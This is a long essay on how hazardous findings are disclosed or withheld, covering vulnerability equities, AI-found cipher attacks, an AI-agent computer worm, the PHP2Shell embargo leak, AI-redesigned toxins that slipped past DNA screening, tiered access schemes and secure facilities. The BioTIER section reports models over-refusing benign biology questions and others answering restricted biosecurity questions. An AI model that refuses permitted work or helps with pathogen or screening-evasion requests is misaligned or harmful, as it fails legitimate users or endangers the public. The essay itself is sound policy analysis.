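A government agency has an option that an honest researcher doesn't: it can keep the flaw and use it to break into other people's computers. American agencies settle this through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017. ("Equities" is official language for the interests at stake.)

An agency that finds a flaw nobody else seems to know about submits it to a secretariat at the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence. The secretariat tells the other agencies, which have five working days to claim an interest and to agree or object to the proposed course. Disputes go to a review board with members from ten bodies: the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the departments of Defense, Justice, Homeland Security,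 State, Treasury, Commerce and Energy. The board votes if it can't reach consensus, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. If the decision is to disclose, the government tries to tell the maker within seven working days. If the flaw is kept secret, the board reconsiders the decision each year.

The US government's Vulnerabilities Equities Process groups its criteria for withholding a software flaw under defence, intelligence and law enforcement, commerce, and foreign relations. Members consider how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the same flaw, how much damage it could do, and whether users would install a patch. They weigh this against the intelligence the flaw could yield and whether the government could get that intelligence another way. They also consider how American companies and alliances would be affected if people learned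 that the government had known about the flaw.

The case for keeping some flaws secret is that disclosing them can mean giving up intelligence that would have stopped an attack. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cybersecurity policy under President Obama, made this argument in 2014. But he also wrote that a huge stockpile of undisclosed flaws would not be in the national interest.

Critics object that agencies can buy a hacking tool under an agreement that stops them from disclosing how it works. In 2016 the FBI paid for a way into the iPhone of one of the San Bernardino attackers, then declined to submit the flaw for review because it had not bought the rights to the technical details. Critics also object that the NSA is both secretariat and interested party, and that the review process rests on executive policy, which a president can change without Congress. The public can't judge how well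 the process works. The first unclassified figures, for fiscal year 2023, showed that the government disclosed 39 flaws, ten of which it had kept in earlier years, but not how many it was still keeping. A retained flaw is also safe only while the government can guard it, and thieves have stolen government exploits that others then used.

A board of ten agencies can debate thirty-nine disclosures a year case by case. It probably couldn't continue to do so if the agencies began using AI to find flaws at the rate companies now do.

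### The HAWK and AES attacks

The first of three cases from 2026 was the easiest to handle. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that on 28 July Anthropic published two attacks found by Mythos Preview. The attacks target encryption methods themselves rather than mistakes in the software that uses them.

One attack weakens HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message. HAWK had come through two years of expert review, and the US standards agency NIST is considering it among several schemes designed to resist quantum computers. Mythos found the attack in about 60 hours, using $100,000 worth of computing. The attack cuts the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack.

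The other attack is on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. It works on a version cut down from ten rounds of scrambling to seven. It runs 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best attack, but the attacker would first need the target to encrypt 2<sup>105</sup> (about 4 × 10<sup>31</sup>) messages of the attacker's choosing.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its findings in June. It consulted academics about whether the results were right, gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners, and posted to NIST's public mailing list on the day of release. It then published both papers in full, along with working demonstration code for HAWK and the model's reasoning during the key step of the AES work. There was nothing to patch, because HAWK is only a candidate, so NIST can reject it or its designers can enlarge the keys, and real systems use all ten rounds of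 AES. In CyberScoop's *Here's what Anthropic found when it turned Mythos loose on encryption algorithms*, an executive at Keyfactor, which manages digital identities, said the episode showed NIST's evaluation working.

The company held back details of some further attacks, on weakened versions of other ciphers, because it wanted to check them. Mythos found the AES attack in about a week, but two researchers needed almost a month to become confident it was correct.

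Anthropic left open what researchers should do if a model breaks a cipher that people depend on. The usual 90-day deadline would expire long before most users were safe. A maker can patch a program in weeks, but replacing a widely used cipher takes years because it means changing browsers, bank terminals, satellites and a lot of forgotten equipment. Data that someone recorded before the replacement would stay readable afterward. A ten-year deadline would require many engineers to replace the cipher without revealing why.

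### The worm with no maker to tell

The June paper *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* posed a different problem, because the researchers had no maker to notify and no patch to wait for. It describes self-spreading malware that ran on an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) and worked out a separate attack for each machine it encountered. In 15 week-long trials on a sealed network of 33 machines, the worm spread to about 20 on average. It used common weaknesses, and an owner could fix each of them, but the worm could still try another after one was fixed.

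The research team briefed the Canadian government and published only part of the finding. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* includes the evidence that the worm works, its rate of spread and an outline of its design, but omits the details of how the agent reasons and which tools it has. The team kept the source code, configurations and experimental data. The University of Toronto was still setting up a procedure for qualified researchers to request them, subject to vetting and an agreement on use. Before there was anything to withhold, the team had also chosen not to give the worm any means of covering its tracks, because stealth would have helped criminals and wasn't needed for the demonstration.

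When deciding whether to cut a detail, the researchers asked how much its loss would limit others' understanding of the threat. That is a sensible test, but readers have to accept the implementation without checking it until the vetting procedure opens. The plan also has no end date. Network owners may get better at spotting such worms, but no particular event would make the code safe to publish.

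### The PHP flaws

Unlike the worm, the October case had a software maker, a patch and a date. By some estimates, more than 70 per cent of websites run PHP. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that on 21 October PHP's maintainers fixed two critical flaws that could, under the right conditions, let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The flaws soon became known as PHP2Shell.

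An outside audit had already raised one of these bugs in 2024, according to Greig (2026) in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. Nobody then knew how to use it to take over a server, every proposed fix risked breaking other software, and work stalled and restarted for months. In August 2026 researchers at the security firm Calif produced working attacks, partly with AI tools they had through an OpenAI programme for open-source projects. OpenAI and the firms Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same flaws in their own audits. A Wiz researcher told WIRED, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, that the bug had gone unaddressed because no attacker could use it, "at least, not a human one".

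Calif reported the flaws on 11 August. PHP's maintainers led the fix, while OpenAI and its partners helped test it and informed several American agencies and foreign partners, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws*. Distributors received the patch early. The plan was to release it on 22 October, 72 days after the report and well within the usual 90 days.

The flaws stayed secret for 70 days. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) gives the sequence of events from the Foundation's account, in universal time. At about 15:00 on 20 October, the flaws' catalogue numbers began to spread on forums and social media, without technical details. At 19:30 the project announced that it would release the patch at 14:00 the next day, a day early. Its notice, as described in Help Net Security's *A critical PHP security release is coming today* (2026), gave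 the time and the severity scores but didn't describe the flaws or list the affected versions. Half an hour after the announcement, Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working. It deleted the video, but copies circulated. At 07:41 on 21 October, Chainguard, a company that supplies secured software packages, published packages containing the fix, more than six hours before the agreed time.

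The Foundation accused Chainguard of disregarding weeks of joint work, because attackers could now study the fix while most users still had to wait for it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the decision, saying he had consulted several other researchers, released the fix to everyone rather than only to customers, and told the group immediately, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. The news was already out, which supports his defense, but a patch contains much more information than a catalogue number.

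One of the first leaks came from a self-employed consultant who had no connection with any of the organisations involved. He posted the numbers because he wanted other administrators to be ready. Tom's Hardware reports that he apologised and explained that his contact had told him there was no embargo, and that her contact had told her the same. Security teams can use the Traffic Light Protocol to label information according to who may see it. Red restricts it to named recipients, amber to an organisation and its clients on a need-to-know basis, and green to a trusted community, while clear allows anyone to see it. But Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* concedes that the labels have no legal force, and here the embargo warning seems to have been lost as the news passed from person to person.

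It is hard to say how much harm the leak did. Cloudflare counted thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the release and millions in the hours after it. The Foundation had found no working attack among those circulating beforehand. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, considers the process in some ways a model that broke down at the last moment, which seems fair. The bigger trouble came later. By 19 November, according to Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026), suspected Chinese hackers had used the flaws to get into a network affiliated with the US government, and more than half of the exposed servers were still unpatched. Another day of secrecy would hardly have helped people who hadn't updated after four weeks.

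### A patch gives the flaw away

Even if nothing leaks during an embargo, the patch released at the end shows attackers where to look. They compare the new version of the program with the old one and infer what was wrong. Fastly's *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* describes this as routine work that attackers often finish within hours of a release. Firewall rules have the same drawback, because an attacker can send requests to a protected site, note which ones it blocks, and deduce what the rule is for. Cloudflare switched on its PHP rules about nine hours before the announcement, which protected its customers sooner but also gave outsiders a clue. Fastly complains about an unnamed vendor that did something similar. It competes with Cloudflare and so has a commercial reason to complain, but its reasoning is sound.

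AI shortens the time that defenders have. For instance, the worm broke into machines by reading advisories about three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that working attacks appear within hours of details being published. The custom of holding back technical details for 30 or 45 days after a patch assumes that attackers can't easily reconstruct them, which is becoming less true.

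Maintainers can sometimes avoid the problem by publishing a workaround before the fix. PHP's *News Archive* (2026) describes a related flaw that came to light just after the emergency. The team advised users to switch off one feature and held back the full advisory until its next regular release. It could wait because the flaw affected only an unusual setup and the same advice was already public.

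The other strain is that AI finds flaws much faster than people can fix them. On 2 November Anthropic's dashboard listed 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside firms had checked 6,376 of these and confirmed 94 per cent. The company had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, more than half of them without an outside check. Maintainers had replied to 3,635 of these reports and patched 629 flaws, about one in eight of those reported. Some of the reports were only days old, so the proportion should rise. But Anthropic and its partners had not yet reported many of the confirmed flaws because they lacked the capacity.

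Anthropic tries to avoid overwhelming projects by agreeing a pace with them before sending many reports, but this doesn't shorten the wait for fixes. Suppose a small project can fix five flaws a month and an AI finds 40. If the finder reports them all at once, the project patches the last ones after eight months, five months past the deadline. If the finder sends five a month, the project meets every deadline, but the finder holds the last five for seven months before reporting them. Either way, users are exposed to those last flaws for eight months. In the second case, no deadline applies for most of that time, and users' safety depends on the finder's security and on nobody else running a similar search.

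So far the consequences seem milder than one would expect from the number of new bugs. In July, CyberScoop cited a report that the flood of bugs had not materially changed the level of threat across the internet. PHP2Shell came later, but one emergency does not show that the overall level has risen.

### Findings that have no patch

The natural deadline for disclosing a software flaw is roughly the time a competent maker needs to write a patch and users need to install it. Let *u*(*t*) be the share of systems still vulnerable at time *t*. If publishing the details would do harm *L* when every system is vulnerable, publishing them at time *t* would do roughly *L* × *u*(*t*). Waiting is worthwhile while *u* is falling quickly, but not once it levels off. In practice *u* does fall, and the finder can track the decline, but it seldom reaches zero. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about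 half of the vulnerable PHP systems might never receive a patch, and Greig notes that PHP versions older than 8.2 no longer get updates.

For most dangerous findings in biology, *u* hardly changes. The closest equivalent to a software patch is a vaccine, but developers need months or years to make one, if they can, and health services then have to vaccinate billions of people. A method for making a virus more contagious will therefore be about as dangerous next year as it is today. If its holders would not publish it now, they have no reason to publish it later unless they learn something in the meantime. In the bird flu dispute, the WHO's advisers wanted to delay publication, not prevent it, but had no patch date to help them set the length of the delay.

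A software researcher who threatens to publish a flaw in 90 days puts pressure on a company that can fix it. A virologist has no equivalent company to pressure, so the same deadline would only determine when the harm happens.

Each field has some findings that can be patched and some that can't. If an AI-designed protein slips past the software that screens DNA orders, the software's makers can update it, and a finder could reasonably give them 90 days before publishing. The worm's code can't be patched any more than most pathogens can, and a break in a widely used cipher would be nearly impossible to patch. For findings like these, the closest substitute for a deadline is the re-evaluation date that Navaie proposed for AI safety research, though the holders may have no better reason to publish on that date than they had before.

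## Who is given access to a withheld finding, and on what terms?

If the weakness a finding reveals can't be patched, its holders may keep the finding from the public for years, but people who build defences still need it. The US government never managed to get the withheld details of the bird flu papers to those people. Microsoft and its partners achieved something close to this in October 2025, when *Science* published their study of AI-redesigned proteins and a small non-profit took charge of the parts the paper left out.

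### How Microsoft tested DNA screening

A scientist who designs a protein on a computer usually orders the DNA that encodes it from a company such as Twist Bioscience. The company checks the customer and uses software to compare the order with known toxins and pathogens, mainly by looking for similar sequences. In late 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann set out to test whether open-source AI design tools could change a toxic protein's sequence enough to evade the software. If the tools worked, the altered protein would keep its shape, which largely determines what a protein does.

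They began with ricin, a plant toxin. Horvitz recalls in a Microsoft Research podcast that thousands of reworded versions got past the screening at Twist and at another large supplier, Integrated DNA Technologies. Jacob Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies makes one of the screening programs, told The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, that 10,000 versions of a toxin went through his software "like a hot knife through butter". A White House biosecurity official called the result the first zero-day in AI and biosecurity, using the term for a software flaw its maker doesn't yet know about.

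The team then told the screening companies privately, much as a software researcher who had found a flaw would, and Wittmann says that the major ones had a first fix within a week or two. To find out whether the fix worked on anything besides ricin, the team widened the test to 72 proteins, of which 62 were toxins (most subject to export controls) and ten came from viruses. It generated between a few hundred and a couple of thousand variants of each. Software predicted the structures of roughly 70,000 variants, and the team scored them on how realistic they looked and how closely they matched the original shape. Variants that scored well on both were the most likely to work as the original does, so screening most needed to catch those.

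Before the fix, the tools differed widely in how many variants they flagged, and some flagged almost none. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *The Paraphrase Project*, report that the patches greatly improved detection of the variants most likely to work. In about July 2024, the team described the problem and the fix to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that now has more than 40 members. The first public version of the paper followed that December.

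An outside expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain objected that the improvements worked in the cases tested but didn't solve the problem in general. The team largely agrees. Its method starts from a known dangerous protein, and Wittmann expects future tools to design proteins that resemble nothing known, which will be much harder to screen. A later paper by the same group, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested whether patched software could still recognise reworded sequences cut into short pieces. The results were fairly encouraging for the present, as two of the four tools recognised the sequences reliably and the other two improved after an upgrade. But the design tools in the *Science* study were already two years old when it came out, and James Diggans of Twist would like the exercise repeated every six months.

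### What IBBIS holds, and how it decides

Finding the flaw, fixing it and writing it up took a few months. By Wittmann's account, the team then spent between a year and a half and two years working out what to publish. Some advisers wanted everything public, arguing that nobody can build a defence against a problem they can't examine. Others thought the worst case was so bad that researchers should never share such information. When the team submitted a cautious version to *Science*, the peer reviewers asked for some of the omitted details.

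The authors went back through the material and considered how much each item would help someone who meant harm, given what was already public. As a result, they restored a good deal of it. Tessa Alexanian, a co-author and technical lead at the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), says the published paper contains much more information than the December 2024 preprint.

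The three kinds of material that remained would each save an attacker a different amount of work. The reworded sequences alone would spare someone from setting up the design tools. A record of which sequences the screening had flagged would make them considerably more useful, since it would show which ones had got through. The complete code would let someone produce new variants of other proteins with little effort. IBBIS holds these as separate tiers, so an applicant can receive one without the others.

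Applicants give IBBIS their identity, their affiliation and what they intend to do, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. The committee assumes that most people should get access and looks for reasons to refuse. An applicant with no recognisable institution can explain why. Rejected applicants receive a list of the reasons and can dispute them. Accepted applicants sign an agreement suited to the material, which includes a promise not to disclose it.

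Suppose an engineer at a new company is writing screening software and wants to know whether it catches the variants that older programs missed. She needs the sequences and the record of which ones the older programs flagged. She has no obvious need for the code that generated the sequences, so the committee could reasonably give her the data and refuse the code. A developer who wanted to test screening software against proteins outside the original 72 would have a much better case for the code.

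Under the terms described in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, IBBIS can declassify material once the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation will take over if IBBIS has to close. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and review permanently, an arrangement modelled on a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford University. The announcement doesn't give the amount.

Controlled access needs funding because checking applicants is slow. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, describe a small international organisation (unnamed, but probably IBBIS) with a very similar set of data and code. Its main difficulty was paying for staff time for each applicant and for lawyers to write the agreements and deal with export controls.

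Microsoft believes *Science* is the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access as a way of managing an information hazard. Controlling access was easier than it was for American officials in 2012, because IBBIS is a private body managing one collection of files that no health agency needs to track an outbreak. Screening companies had also widely adopted the fix before the paper came out.

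Alexanian calls the scheme a pilot and has asked people who try and fail to get access to explain why. Its fairness would be easier to judge from how many people apply, how long they wait and whom the committee turns away than from the written rules.

### Restricting data, tools or people

IBBIS controls access to the products of one study, while three proposals would set rules for whole classes of material. The proposals differ in what they restrict.

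In *Science* in 2026, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed biosecurity data levels, which would apply to data before anyone trains a model on them. The controls concentrate on new virology data, especially measurements that link a virus's genetic sequence to how easily it spreads, how ill it makes people or how well it evades immunity. Access conditions would be stricter for more hazardous data, and most other biological data would stay open. This approach fits one developer's description of a biological AI tool, given to Carter and Butchello, as a condensed form of its training data. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the controls conflict with the needs of health agencies during an outbreak, when agencies want to share these same measurements widely and within days. The controls would also do little about measurements that are already public.

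Carter and Butchello, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, restrict access to the AI tools themselves. They sort tools into four levels by how much they could help with misuse. The lowest level includes a model that predicts whether two proteins will interact, and the highest includes one trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new experiments. What a user must show to get access depends on the tool's level and on whether the user downloads the whole model or sends requests to a copy the developer runs.

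| Risk level of the tool | To download the full model | To use it on the developer's computers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Open to all | Open to all |
| 2 (low) | Identity and a legitimate affiliation | Open to all |
| 3 (medium) | The same, and a reason to use it | Identity and a legitimate affiliation |
| 4 (high) | The same, and a specific project that needs it | The same, and a reason to use it |

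Hosting a model lowers the requirement for access by one step because the developer can monitor how people use it and cut them off. Even a count of requests can reveal odd behaviour. Someone who downloads the model can remove any safeguards and pass it on.

The checks are fairly ordinary. For basic access, the developer confirms an email address and looks up the institution. If users must also give a reason, the developer may ask them for identification or a video call, and looks for publications or some other link to science. For a project at the highest level, the developer asks for funding documents or telephones someone else at the institution who knows the work. DNA companies already go further for risky orders and often ask for signed approval from the customer's biosafety officer, which seems right because they ship physical material.

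Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue in *Know Your Scientist* that software can't reliably tell from a protein's sequence whether the protein is dangerous, so it makes more sense to ask who is designing it. They model this approach on banking. A bank can't see what a transfer will pay for, so it verifies its customers and looks for suspicious patterns.

Under this scheme, a scientist applies through an employer, which confirms the scientist's identity and vouches for the project. The company or laboratory that hosts the AI tool decides which employers to trust, and demands more of them for riskier tools. It then screens what each user generates and watches for changes over time. For example, a design resembling a flu protein would pass a quick review if the user had said she was developing flu vaccines, but would get a closer look if she had said she was studying mitochondria. A person,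 never the software, decides whether to suspend an account.

Under Feldman and colleagues' scheme, an employer that keeps vouching for bad users could lose access for all its staff, which gives employers a reason to be careful. American rules on dangerous pathogens already divide the work similarly. The government lists the agents and the people barred from them, while each laboratory controls who handles which agents. The threat of cutting off a whole institution is less convincing when the institution is large, because both sides know that a host that cut off a major university over one user would lose hundreds of legitimate ones.

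The three proposals are largely compatible, and each covers a gap in the others. A dataset on how a virus spreads might fall under the data levels, a model trained on it would be at the top of NTI's table, and a university could vouch for the people who use that model. However, a researcher might have to go through three sets of checks to answer one question.

### Nobody, verified researchers or everyone

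*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark by researchers at SecureBio, tests whether AI models refuse the right questions. Fifteen specialists wrote its 542 questions and sorted each one by who should get an answer.

| Class | Questions | Who should get an answer | Example of the subject matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance | 249 | Nobody, apart from specially vetted biosecurity evaluators | How to obtain a dangerous live pathogen |
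| Biomedical dual-use research | 149 | Verified researchers | Detailed methods of virus engineering |
| Related biology | 144 | Everyone | Ordinary laboratory techniques, and general facts about risky subjects |

Detailed help with evading DNA screening belongs to the first class. A verified virologist would therefore get answers about virus engineering but not about evading screening, the subject of Microsoft's study. Somebody who writes screening software might get those answers, because they can't do the job properly without a list of sequences that screening misses. The virologist may be just as trustworthy but has no use for such a list. So a vetting committee has to judge what an applicant needs as well as whether to trust them.

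The team tested 52 models as a member of the public would use them, so a model should have refused all 398 restricted questions in the first two classes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest, refusing 96.4 per cent. At the other end, DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6 per cent. Most models answered nearly all the questions that everyone should be able to ask, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3 per cent. The ones it wrongly refused were mostly general questions close to a dangerous subject.

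These scores measure whether a model supplied the substance of what the user wanted, not whether the answer was correct, so they are an upper limit on how much hazardous knowledge the models gave away. They also go out of date quickly, because a hosted model may later explain something it once refused to explain, or the reverse. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rose from 45.5 to 73.5 per cent, while GPT-5.5's fell from 67.2 to 52.3 per cent.

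Marshall and colleagues treated one of their own results as an information hazard. Nearly every model, including the four strictest, failed to refuse one subject in the most dangerous class, so they identify that subject only by a code. They do publish a ranking that shows which models refuse least. They hope it will embarrass developers into doing better, which is plausible, and anyone willing to try a few models could discover the same information.

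### When access to a model is access to the finding

A committee's careful control of files may achieve little if an applicant can get the same knowledge from an AI model. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 restricted questions, and adding five other permissive models raised the total to only 388. For knowledge that models already contain, the strictest developer's refusals protect the public only from people who don't try another model, at least where the permissive model's answers are right.

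A capable model can also produce findings that aren't in its training data. Calif's embargo on the PHP flaws kept its description of them private, but anyone with comparable tools could still examine the same code, and three other organisations found the flaws too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes something similar in the natural sciences, where AI "co-scientists" have rediscovered unpublished results.

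Anyone given access to a model that can produce hazardous findings may also obtain many findings that nobody has made yet. Anthropic had to decide who should have this kind of access when it chose which organisations would get Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Vetting people for a model is harder than vetting them for a file. The IBBIS committee knows exactly what file it would release and can ask whether the applicant's stated purpose requires it. Someone given access to a general model can state a good purpose when applying and later ask about something else, so the developer has to rely less on the initial check and more on monitoring how people use the model.

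Developers have found several arrangements between full release and complete withholding. Google DeepMind lets anyone use AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, on its own server, but only academic and other non-commercial users can download the model. One American national laboratory is much stricter with its detailed model of how epidemics would spread through the US population. Only federal agencies may request results, and the laboratory runs the scenarios itself and explains the outcomes in a series of briefings. This keeps the model about as secure as the laboratory, but each run takes so much computing that the laboratory can fulfill few requests. The group also has trouble publishing because most journals want readers to have the model.

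Such restrictions are unusual in biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3 per cent had any safeguards. It also cites a study that rated 23 per cent of the highest-performing tools as having high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5 per cent were fully open-source, so about one in seven of the highest-performing tools were both fully open-source and rated as having high potential for misuse. NTI's framework can no longer restrict those tools, because people have already downloaded them. It can still apply to their successors, which matters if the successors are much better.

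### Affiliation and intent

A committee can learn from a university address where someone works, but very little about what they intend to do. Feldman and colleagues concede that a malicious person with a real job could do legitimate work while slowly collecting what they need, and that a government could set up a false institution to vouch for its agents. They expect their scheme to deter individuals acting alone more than it deters states.

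A weak check can still be worth having. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one applicant in 10,000 means harm, and that the process turns away nine in ten such people along with one in twenty honest ones. The chance that an admitted user is malicious falls from one in 10,000 to about one in 95,000. But for every 10,000 applicants, the process also refuses about 500 honest people and an average of 0.9 malicious ones, so a rejected applicant is almost certainly innocent. That is a strong argument for IBBIS's practice of giving reasons and hearing objections. It is also an argument against a shared blacklist, which Feldman and colleagues propose so that someone expelled from one service can't move to another. They would list only people expelled for misuse, but if reviewers made mistakes at anything like this rate, most of the names on the list would belong to honest scientists who had lost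 access to every tool at once.

Even if a recipient's affiliation reveals nothing about their intentions, it gives the committee someone to contact and investigators a place to start if the material leaks. People who expect to be traced may also behave better, although this won't deter anyone who doesn't mind being caught.

### Researchers outside rich institutions

The usual signs of legitimacy are an affiliation with a known university, a list of publications and a grant. Carter and Butchello report that relying on such signs favours established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the global South. A scientist at a young institute in a low-income country may have none of them, even though the next outbreak could easily begin nearby.

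*Know Your Scientist* proposes that hosts refuse access to anyone on American sanctions and export-control lists. A researcher whose university is on one of those lists would lose access whatever she was working on. The paper would let institutions sponsor outsiders, including independent researchers. That helps people with good connections, but it makes them depend on the goodwill of a sponsor who takes the blame if anything goes wrong.

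Who runs the system may also affect who is willing to use it. Staff at American national laboratories told Carter and Butchello that they had the computers, lawyers and procedures to host such tools, but foreign scientists might hesitate to register with a US government body. One interviewee added that some researchers fear identifying themselves at all, because their interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

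Carter and Butchello's main answer is hosted access. A free download is of little use to a laboratory without powerful computers or someone who can run the software. A hosted version with a simple interface, and no checks at the lower risk levels, could reach more scientists than the download does. They also want people to judge unusual cases, because an automatic check would reject anyone with an unfamiliar email address. Both measures cost money, and Carter and Butchello ask research funders to pay for the computing.

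The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which finances vaccine development, has committed to a platform that offers broad and equitable access to its biological AI tools. A funder like CEPI already knows the groups it supports, so unlike a stranger reading applications, it can vouch for a small laboratory that has no reputation elsewhere. Carter and Butchello's case studies include an unnamed international vaccine funder, very likely CEPI, that expected users from all over the world. It planned to put rules on responsible sharing into its contracts but hadn't decided how to vet everyone. Some of its models might also contain human genetic data or fall under export controls, and either could stop it sharing them with the countries it most wants to reach. CEPI's commitment shows that a funder takes the objection seriously, but not yet that a worldwide system can be both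 open and careful.

### After the download

Agreements are easiest to enforce while the user still needs something from the owner. A host can close an account, and its logs will show what the user did before that. Once someone has the files, the owner may never learn if they copy them. Carter and Butchello suggest that recipients of the two riskiest kinds of tool sign a promise not to share them, instead of clicking a box. A signed promise is harder to forget and gives the owner grounds to sue. But the owner must first discover the breach, work out which recipient was responsible and find a court with jurisdiction over them, and a judgment won't retrieve the copies.

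The surest safeguard is to have approved people work on the files inside a closed computing environment that blocks downloads, although this costs more and makes some kinds of research awkward. IBBIS instead sends data to users after they sign an agreement, so it relies heavily on choosing them well and on their keeping their word. That may be enough for sequences that older screening software missed, since they should become less useful to an attacker as companies improve their tools. A signed agreement would do little to protect a finding that stays dangerous, such as a method for making a virus more contagious.

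## What do secure facilities protect against, and what gets past them?

Unlike IBBIS, a secure facility keeps the files in place and brings people or their programs to them. It may be a guarded room, a set of computers with no outside connection, or an enclave where researchers run code on data they never receive. Organisations often combine these, and all of them are better at keeping files from leaving than at stopping people from passing on what they know.

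### Accredited rooms

American agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence in SCIFs (sensitive compartmented information facilities), rooms that must meet a standard called ICD 705. An official accredits each room before anyone uses it for classified work. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft written for a cross-industry task force, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose that AI developers build to much of the same standard.

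ICD 705 covers wall construction, alarms, entrance control and soundproofing. It also covers the faint radio signals that computers and cables give off, which someone nearby can sometimes use to reconstruct the data. Builders block these signals with metal shielding and filtered power supplies. Thiergart and colleagues want a small lobby with two sets of doors at every entrance, so nobody can slip in behind an authorised person. They also want two people present wherever staff work unescorted near protected material.

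A secure room protects against eavesdroppers and intruders, and if guards keep phones out, it also stops people from photographing screens. But people can still leave with what they remember of the material they read.

The draft lets the developer's own chief security officer accredit the room, so the company would be judging its own building. This changes a part of the government system that seems worth keeping.

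### Computers cut off from outside networks

An air-gapped computer has no connection to the internet or any other outside network, so an attacker abroad can't log in directly and has to work through a person, a supplier or a device that crosses the gap. Something always crosses it, because staff need to bring in software and data and take out results.

A facility can control data crossing its boundary with a data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) includes diodes in a design for buildings that would run trained AI models and protect them from the most capable states. An inward diode lets users send in a question without opening a way out on the same cable. The answer has to leave by another path, which needs its own safeguards. RAND believes that builders could start now with proven technology, but the limited connections,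 fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for most uses. It recommends such buildings for national security and emergency response.

Thiergart and colleagues propose an isolated network that can span several buildings. Encrypted lines would connect the buildings, and each line would use two encryption devices from different suppliers so that a flaw in one would not expose the traffic. They list as an open question whether any long-distance line is safe from a determined state. Inside the network, a smaller enclave would contain the machines that handle a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. As a last defence, hardware would limit how fast data can leave the enclave.

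A cap on how fast data can leave a facility helps protect model weights, but it does little to protect short written findings. At an illustrative cap of one megabit per second, a thief would need about three months to copy out one terabyte of weights, and somebody should notice in that time. A 3,000-character page of text would take about a fortieth of a second.

Attacks can also come in through the hardware and data a facility brings in. A manufacturer may have tampered with a chip, or someone may have planted harmful examples in a dataset. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding outside data in a separate area until software and a human reviewer have checked it, but they concede that the best available checks are not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

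### Sending the code to the data

OpenSAFELY lets researchers analyse the medical records of tens of millions of patients in England without handing the records over. The University of Oxford's Bennett Institute built it for research on COVID-19. In 2026, NHS England, which controls the data, opened it to other health research.

Its rules follow the Five Safes, a widely used model for access to confidential data. OpenSAFELY's *Safe data access* phrases them as five questions. Does the project make good use of the data (safe projects)? Do the researchers have the right training (safe people)? How easily could someone identify an individual in the data (safe data)? Are there technical controls on access (safe settings)? Could the released results still reveal confidential information (safe outputs)?

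Suppose a researcher wants to know whether patients on a particular asthma drug go to hospital more often than other asthma patients. Her query would go through these steps:

1. **Application.** She describes the study and gets a favourable opinion from an NHS research ethics committee. The Bennett Institute checks that the application is complete and feasible, and OpenSAFELY then passes it to NHS England, which decides.
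2. **Training.** She takes a course from the Office for National Statistics to become an accredited researcher. It covers data security and the ways in which published figures can identify people, according to the Bennett Institute's *The OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023).
3. **Writing the code.** She writes her analysis and tests it on dummy data, which lets her find mistakes without touching a real record.
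4. **Running it.** She submits the code through a website. It runs in a secure zone at an organisation that already holds the records, such as TPP, which supplies record systems to GP surgeries.
5. **Preparing the results.** She looks at the output inside the zone, using a tool called Airlock. She hides or rounds any figure that might identify a patient, and asks for the release of only the files she needs.
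6. **Checking.** Two trained checkers look for anything that could reveal a patient and confirm that the results match the approved project. OpenSAFELY's *Releasing research outputs from the Level 4 server* also limits the types of file, their size and the number of rows in a table.
7. **Release.** The results leave the zone, and only people with the right role can see them until she publishes. A permanent public log shows who ran code on the records, who released results, and when.

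Checking outputs can be quick. The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) covers 447 requests between July 2021 and October 2022. Checkers answered 91 per cent of them within a week and 49 per cent within two days. An answer can be a request for changes, so release may take longer. In a sample of 75 reviews, about 55 per cent took less than ten minutes of work.

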